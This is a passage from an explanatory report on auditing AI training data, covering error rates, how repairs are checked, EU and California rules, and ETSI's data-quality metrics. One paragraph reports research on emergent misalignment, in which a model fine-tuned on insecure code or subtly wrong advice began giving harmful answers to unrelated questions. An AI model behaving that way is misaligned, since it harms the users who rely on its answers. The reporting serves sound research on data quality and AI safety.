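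Li and colleagues' untreated model also became more toxic, so these results conflict mainly over what happens after treatment. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that the type of content removed also matters. Filtering out specialised knowledge related to biological threats gave lasting protection, perhaps because a model can't easily use facts it never learned. But filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack, perhaps because a model has to understand abuse to avoid it.

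A developer who plans to detoxify the model after pretraining therefore has some reason to keep recognisable toxic text in the pretraining data. The argument is much weaker for fine-tuning data, where a hateful answer is an example for the model to copy. The argument also gives no reason to keep wrong dates or mistranslations, which Li and colleagues did not test.

### How much an error rate matters to the model

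An overall error rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn about a particular subject. Suppose a dataset of a million paragraphs has six about the Anglo-Zanzibar War, and five of them name the wrong sultan. Those errors add only 0.0005 percentage points to the overall error rate, but they affect five-sixths of the paragraphs about the war. Auditors should therefore report whether errors are scattered or concentrated in a few subjects.

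In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tried to find the error rate a model can tolerate in its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers correct. Models trained on mostly wrong answers did badly, and performance in finance, health and law rose steeply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%.

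The effect of a small share of wrong answers is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its results section describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant, but its conclusion describes a dramatic drop in performance and safety at 10%. The comparison is also flawed because the "100% correct" point in the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so some of the drop could come from fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, which sells training data and so has a financial interest in the result.

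Wrong answers in training data can also affect a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, researchers found that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to general questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that the effect depended on the share of incorrect data, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for auditors because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

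Later work suggests the effect is far from inevitable. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. It tended to appear late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at the task. Since every example in the harmful training sets was meant to be faulty, these experiments can't show what happens when 2% of a dataset is wrong by accident.

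Some harmful influences also come from patterns across a dataset and are not visible in any single item. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites several studies in which models became misaligned after training on harmless or unrelated data.

This research does not establish a universal tolerable error rate. The same data can also affect models differently. In *DataShield*, fine-tuning on Alpaca severely reduced the safety of Qwen2.5 but caused no obvious loss in Llama 3. To find out whether the errors in a particular dataset matter, a developer can train one model on the original data and another on the repaired data, then compare them on questions about the subjects where the audit found errors.

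### Auditing the repairs

Dataset makers often repair a dataset and release it without another audit. The panel would learn little about the rest of the dataset by rereading the 400 corrected items, so it needs to check a new random sample.

Suppose the first audit found defects in 12% of 400 items, and a new sample of 400 taken after the repair has defects in 6%. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the repair almost certainly helped. If the new rate were 10%, the drop could easily be due to chance.

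A more sensitive test is to draw 300 of the items the repair changed and show reviewers the old and new versions without saying which is which. If none of the 300 got worse, then by the rule of three the repair probably harmed no more than 1% of the items it changed. This test covers only the changed items, so it can't detect defects the repair missed.

An audit can also go out of date when the makers rebuild the dataset. The 2021 audit of OSCAR judged single lines, but the 2022 edition came from a new crawl and consisted of whole documents, so the audit's results can't be applied to it. Even rebuilding from the same crawl can change the dataset, because OSCAR's makers used a list of adult websites, with about 3.7 million entries, that its maintainer updates two or three times a week.

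Auditors can sometimes reuse results from an earlier audit when a dataset is revised. If 70% of the new edition consists of unchanged old items, they can treat the old and new items as two strata. Suppose 5% of the surviving items from the first sample are defective, and 12% of a new sample of the added items are. The combined defect rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 12%, or 7.1%. This only works if each item has a permanent identifier and the audit report identifies the exact version audited.

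Identifiers also help people who already have a copy, because the makers can publish a list of corrections for users to apply to their own files. Dodge and colleagues set up a public page where anyone could report problems with C4. But neither the corrections nor the reports would repair a model already trained on the faulty version.

### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to examine training data for possible biases and to make it as complete and free of errors as possible for its intended purpose. It sets no pass mark like the Chinese one and doesn't require an expert panel.

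These rules don't yet apply. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the data-governance duties themselves are unchanged. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. As of October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so developers still have little official guidance on when a dataset is sufficiently free of errors.

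### ETSI's 18 metrics

ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) offers formulas that developers could use. ETSI is a European standards organisation, but this is a technical report, not a binding standard. The report defines 18 metrics, including completeness, accuracy, timeliness, anonymity and two kinds of bias. None specifically measures translation quality or hate speech.

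The metric closest to an expert audit is label quality:

label quality = labels that match an expert-approved answer / labels checked

In ETSI's example, seven of ten labels on objects in road scenes pass, so the score is 70%. The score depends on which labels the auditors check. ETSI tested the metric on US census data labelled by whether each person earned more than $50,000. It checked only the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, found that all had the high-income label, and reported 100%. Those people made up about 0.5% of the 32,561 records and were among the easiest to label correctly.

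ETSI acknowledges that accuracy is often impossible to calculate without an outside source of truth. An expert panel could supply one for text. Two other metrics, lineage and traceability, measure how much of the data has a documented origin and history. They would help auditors trace a defect to the step that caused it.

### Public summaries of training data

Separate laws require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In the EU, this duty has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. The official template covers every stage of training but lets developers report dataset sizes in broad ranges and requires little information about licensed data, as the think tank Open Future notes in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

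Companies were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found that, before enforcement began, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models with only a short description of their training data, in much less detail than the template calls for.

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including copyrighted material, synthetic data, and any cleaning or filtering. The AI company xAI argues that the law violates its right to free speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and LawAI reports that the case is now before an appeals court. Neither California's law nor the EU's summary rule requires developers to publish a measured error rate.

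Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detailed dataset summaries would still hide the most important decisions. Summaries list what is in a dataset but not why its makers included it, how their web crawlers chose pages, or which alternatives they rejected. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make a series of improvised choices look like an orderly plan, so readers can't see where someone might have objected.

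C4 supports his argument. A public summary could accurately state, "We removed documents containing offensive words," but readers wouldn't learn from it that the filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English. Dodge and colleagues discovered this only because they could rebuild the unfiltered text.

Explanations alone may not solve the problem, because a company can give a plausible reason for a bad decision. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites evidence from nutrition labels that disclosure rules are hard to enforce, and argues that disclosure may not achieve what policymakers want. It would help to publish the filtering rules with a random sample of what each one removed, wherever privacy and copyright allow. Outside experts could then audit the removals as well as the remaining data.
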